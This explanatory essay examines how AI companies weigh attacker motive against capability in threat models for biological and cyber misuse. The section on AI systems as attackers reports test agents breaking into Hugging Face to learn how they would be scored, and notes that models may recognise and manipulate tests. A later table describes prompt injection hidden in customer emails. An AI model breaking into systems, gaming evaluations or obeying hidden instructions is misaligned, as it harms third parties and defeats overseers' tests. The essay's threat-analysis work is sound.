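Brown and Cox added that attackers may react to the estimate. If they avoid the attacks that defenders rank as most likely, the ranking becomes inaccurate. Similarly, a public statement that no one would bother with an attack may draw attackers to it, because they will expect nobody to be watching.

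The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 review, describes three models that calculate the attackers' choice. One of them assumes that attackers can see the defences and will then do as much damage as they can. In simplified form, the defender chooses the defence *d* that gives

the smallest value of [the largest *D*(*d*, *a*) over all attacks *a*],

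where *D*(*d*, *a*) is the damage that attack *a* would do despite defence *d*.

This model's only assumption about motive is that attackers want what the defender most fears. The committee thought a captured al Qaeda training manual supported the assumption, but accepted that other terrorists might have different priorities. If they do, the defender suffers less damage than the model predicts. But a defender who prepares for the worst possible attacker may spend a lot of money defending against attacks that nobody wants to make.

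### Thresholds based on capability

AI companies mostly start from what a model could help someone do. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which have helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The threshold does not depend on how many people want such weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards even during development for a model at the Critical level. Google DeepMind's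 *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies on capability levels.

In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It based this judgment on test results and expert assessments and did not need to show that anyone planned to misuse the model.

Companies still weigh motive when they decide which dangers to consider. OpenAI uses a structured risk assessment to choose which capabilities to track, and one criterion is that the harm be plausible. Under its policy, Anthropic considers the kinds of team that could realistically attempt an attack. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that people who attempt mass murder have motives that are "sometimes known, sometimes unknown". It prioritized biological weapons because the expected harm could be substantial even if few people try to use them.

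The main advantage of starting from capability is that companies can test it, whereas they could not run a similar test to measure how many people want a biological weapon. Anthropic gave volunteers two days to draft a plan for acquiring one. Those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who could also use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, though every plan still contained critical errors.

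But a score for a written plan doesn't show that an attacker could build a working weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how skilled real attackers would be, and that experts disagree about how much practical experience the work requires. Companies also set their own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold now covers only models that could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic thinks its models may meet the old description but not the new one.

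### Counting attackers and attempts

Other researchers put motive back into the calculation by estimating how many people would try. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has built models of this kind for cyberattacks that use AI. Its researchers divide an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. In simplified form,

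expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose 50 gangs each make four attempts a year, 5 per cent of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 10 per cent and brings in another 150 gangs, the loss rises to $160 million. The higher success rate doubles the loss, and the new gangs quadruple it. A company that tested only how much its model helped an existing gang would miss the larger effect.

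Investigators can roughly count criminal gangs and their attacks, so they can check some of the estimates. For mass killing with a biological weapon, there are too few cases to check estimates against. If experts' estimates of the number of would-be attackers range from five to 500, estimates of the expected harm also vary by a factor of 100, however carefully researchers estimate everything else.

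### How many people want mass death?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of essays on his blog that fears of biological catastrophe are exaggerated, partly because very few people want mass death. The historical record gives him a lot of support, since Aum Shinrikyo is still one of very few groups known to have tried to kill on that scale with disease.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a different conclusion in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He used the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He argued that even a few such people would be enough to cause a disaster if some technology made destruction easy and the world had no better means of stopping them.

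Some evidence suggests that such motives exist. In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to the FBI, he believed that people should not be brought into the world without their consent. Investigators reported that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

An assessor who considered only money, politics, religion and revenge would probably have missed a man who objected to people being born. But the bombing is weaker evidence that anyone wants to destroy civilisation. Bartkus attacked one clinic, and a person can think it wrong to create new lives without wanting to kill everyone. One case is also very little evidence of how common such beliefs are.

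Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report included biological misuse among seven areas of harm. WDBO (2026) reported that some users had tried to use the company's models for research that could have led to biological weapons. People may ask for such help out of curiosity or for legitimate research, so the requests do not show how many users wanted to hurt anyone.

Thorstad and Bostrom could agree that extremely few people want to cause mass death and still disagree about the danger. Suppose 100 million people use an AI system and one in 10 million of them, or ten people, has this motive. If one in 1,000 people with the motive could act on it, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.01. If AI raises that share to one in ten, the expected number rises to 1.

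| Share who want mass death | Number among 100 million users | Capable attackers if 1 in 1,000 are able | Capable attackers if 1 in 10 are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

In the middle row, the chance that at least one of the ten can act rises from about 1 per cent to 65 per cent, although nobody's motives have changed. The figures are invented, and a capable attacker might still give up, fail or get caught. Safeguards can also bring the share who can act back down. But the rarity of the motive is reassuring only if the share of motivated people who can act on it also stays small.

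The lack of past attacks cannot show which row is correct, because with only one in 1,000 able to act, even the top row gives an expected number of 0.1. An accident at Anthropic provided some evidence. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons failed on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later used one of its models to search the conversations. Its staff read 62 flagged conversations that did not come from its own teams or official safety testers, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

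Finding no case among 50,000 contractors is evidence against a share of likely misusers as high as one in 16,700, because with that share the chance of finding none would have been only about 5 per cent. But one in 16,700 would be about 6,000 people among 100 million users. If the true share were one in 10 million, a search of 50,000 people would find nobody more than 99 per cent of the time. The contractors were also at work, mostly had short conversations and probably did not know that the filters were off.

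### When motive and capability go together

The table assumes that people who want mass death are as likely as anyone else to be capable of causing it. Jenkins thought in 1977 that the deranged individuals who most wanted it were the least capable. There is good reason to expect this, because learning to work with dangerous microbes takes years of study and cooperation with colleagues. Someone consumed by hatred may find that hard, and colleagues might notice the hatred.

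A strong motive can lead people to acquire skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They use the case to question the belief that written instructions are of little use without hands-on experience. But Aum Shinrikyo was also highly motivated, and it failed to make effective biological weapons because it lacked practical skill, so the Norwegian's success with explosives may be weak evidence about biological weapons.

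Skill can also create a motive. If the official account is right, Bruce Ivins's work on anthrax vaccines gave him his reason to send the anthrax letters.

How much difference AI makes depends on which of these patterns is more common. Suppose again that ten people want mass death and that AI would make one of them capable of causing it.

| Before AI, the share of them who were able | Expected capable attackers before AI | After AI | Increase |
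|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (less able than most people) | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000 (as able as most people) | 0.01 | 1 | 100 times |
| 1 in 100 (more able than most people) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 times |

AI is therefore most dangerous if Jenkins was right, because a lack of skill has so far held back the people who want mass death. The need for long training used to keep dangerous knowledge from them, but it would no longer protect anyone if they could get the same help from a model.

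Motive also affects who gets past an AI company's safeguards. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so it focuses its filters on blocking that sustained help. A curious user will probably give up after a few refusals, while someone with a strong motive may keep trying. A filter that stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests may therefore stop a much smaller share of the most determined people.

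### AI systems as attackers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test would score them.

Here "motive" means only the result the agents' actions were aimed at, and doesn't imply that the agents had feelings. Of the human motives listed in NIST's 2002 guide, curiosity comes closest, but it would hardly have led anyone to expect this attack. As with LIBOR, the payoff lay outside the system under attack. A Hugging Face employee who worked through NIST's list would have asked who might want to steal models or embarrass the company, and would have had little reason to think about how another company scored its tests.

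The motive was partly familiar, since students have long tried to find out what examiners are looking for. A better list of motives for AI agents would start with the tasks developers give them and the results developers reward. It would also include things that help with almost any task, such as information, access to computers and more time.

Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work, "either deliberately or inadvertently". The policy lets a developer argue at first that its systems are too limited to do this. As they become more capable, the developer will probably also need evidence that they have no tendency to deceive people or sabotage their work. This tendency is the AI equivalent of a human attacker's motive.

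Developers can run the same AI model thousands of times in invented situations, which tests its tendencies more directly than anyone can test a stranger's motives. But Anthropic warns that models may become better at recognising and manipulating tests. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, thousands of good results will not show how it behaves at other times.

Copies of a model also share the same flaws, unlike people in a crowd. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model will break into other systems when it gets a certain kind of task. If a company used 1,000 models with independent flaws, it could expect about ten to do this. If it used 1,000 copies of one model, there would be a 99 per cent chance that none would and a 1 per cent chance that all would. The average is ten in both cases, but a thousand agents attacking together could do far more damage. The copies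 could also make the same attempt at the same moment without arranging it, as a human gang would have to.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers did not intend, from very low to low. The Next Web reports that the company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but it raised the estimate because it was less certain. This was reasonable, since few people had expected the behaviour in those incidents, and it cast doubt on the old list of motives as well as on the risk estimates.

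### Giving each dismissal an expiry date

A threat model for AI can still use motive to decide which defences come first. If two attacks would cause similar harm and cost the same to prevent, it makes sense to start with the one people are known to want to carry out. The lack of a known motive is a much weaker reason to leave out an attack whose harm nobody could undo, such as the release of a contagious disease. A company can correct a wrong judgement about spam after the first complaints arrive, but it may be unable to correct one about a pandemic in time.

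This rule needs a limit, or people could demand a defence against any disaster they can imagine. One possible limit is to require evidence of capability. If tests show that a model could help with an important part of the attack, the company keeps at least a basic defence in place, whatever it believes about attackers' motives. If they don't, the company can hold off on the defence and test the next model.

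For other attacks, a dismissal can have an expiry date, based on how fast conditions are changing. Suppose an attack costs 16 times as much as it would bring in, and AI halves the cost every six months. The attack would break even after four halvings, or two years. A review after one year, when the attack would still cost four times as much as it brought in, would leave time to prepare. If the cost halved every three months, the same review would come too late, because the attack would already break even by then.

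It also helps to write down what would overturn the dismissal before its date. A company that uses an AI model to sort customers' emails might keep a record like this one.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the attack? | Customers hide instructions in emails to change where the model sends them |
| Why leave it out? | It would not be worth it, because a customer gains only a faster reply |
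| What is the worst likely result? | Staff spend a day sorting emails by hand |
| What would overturn this? | The model gets the power to issue refunds, or staff find hidden instructions in an email |
| When does it expire? | In six months |

The entry about refunds matters most. If the model is given the ability to issue refunds, the same attack could earn a customer money, even though the potential attackers are the same people as before. Whoever adds that ability may never have read the threat model, so the record is useful only if someone checks it whenever the model's powers change.

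Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists changes that would lead the company to reassess the risk, such as a change in the number of potential attackers or attackers needing less time with a model than it had assumed. Yet the filters on the contractors' platforms had already been off for months, and Anthropic had not considered those platforms in the report. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the company from recording the affected conversations for review, so its usual monitoring could not have caught the problem. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the biological and chemical risk in February from very low to low.

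A list of warning signs works only for changes that someone thought of and can see. An expiry date is cruder, but it forces a review even when no warning has appeared. However, if an organisation has dismissed 1,000 attacks and each review takes two hours, reviewing them all annually would take 2,000 hours a year, roughly the work of one full-time employee. Reviewing the most harmful attacks every few months and the rest every few years would take much less time.

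### What caution costs

Some intelligence officials think that starting from capability leads people to worry about the wrong things. In May 2006, the director of the US National Counterproliferation Center told Congress that the key questions were about the intentions and abilities of real adversaries, according to testimony quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. He warned that "focusing on technology alone" could lead people to imagine nightmares with no basis in reality.

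The objection is serious, because money spent defending against an attack nobody wants to make is not available for defending against attacks that happen every day. Planners who ignore the attacker entirely can also overrate attacks that no real adversary has the skill to carry out. Capability thresholds avoid part of this problem because they are based on what people with a certain level of training could do with a model's help, but they do not show whether any of those people would try.

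Safeguards also get in the way of honest users. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of an AI system's 100 million users. That is 100,000 people, many of them perhaps students, doctors or biologists. If ten users want mass death, the filter inconveniences 10,000 innocent people for each of them. That would be unreasonable for preventing a minor fraud, but it may be well worth it to prevent a pandemic, provided that the filter works and the innocent people lose only a few minutes. If the filter delays vaccine research, people could also die as a result.

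Companies can reduce this burden by vetting people who need fuller access. In February 2026 Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its filters, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Evidence about motive is most reliable in vetting, because the AI company can check a named person's employer and reasons for asking, which is much easier than guessing the motives of 100 million strangers.

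Vetting can fail as well. If the official account is right, the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a scientist whose employer trusted him to work with it. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that an attacker could probably have got access to its models without the filters until April of that year by taking a job with one of its contractors.
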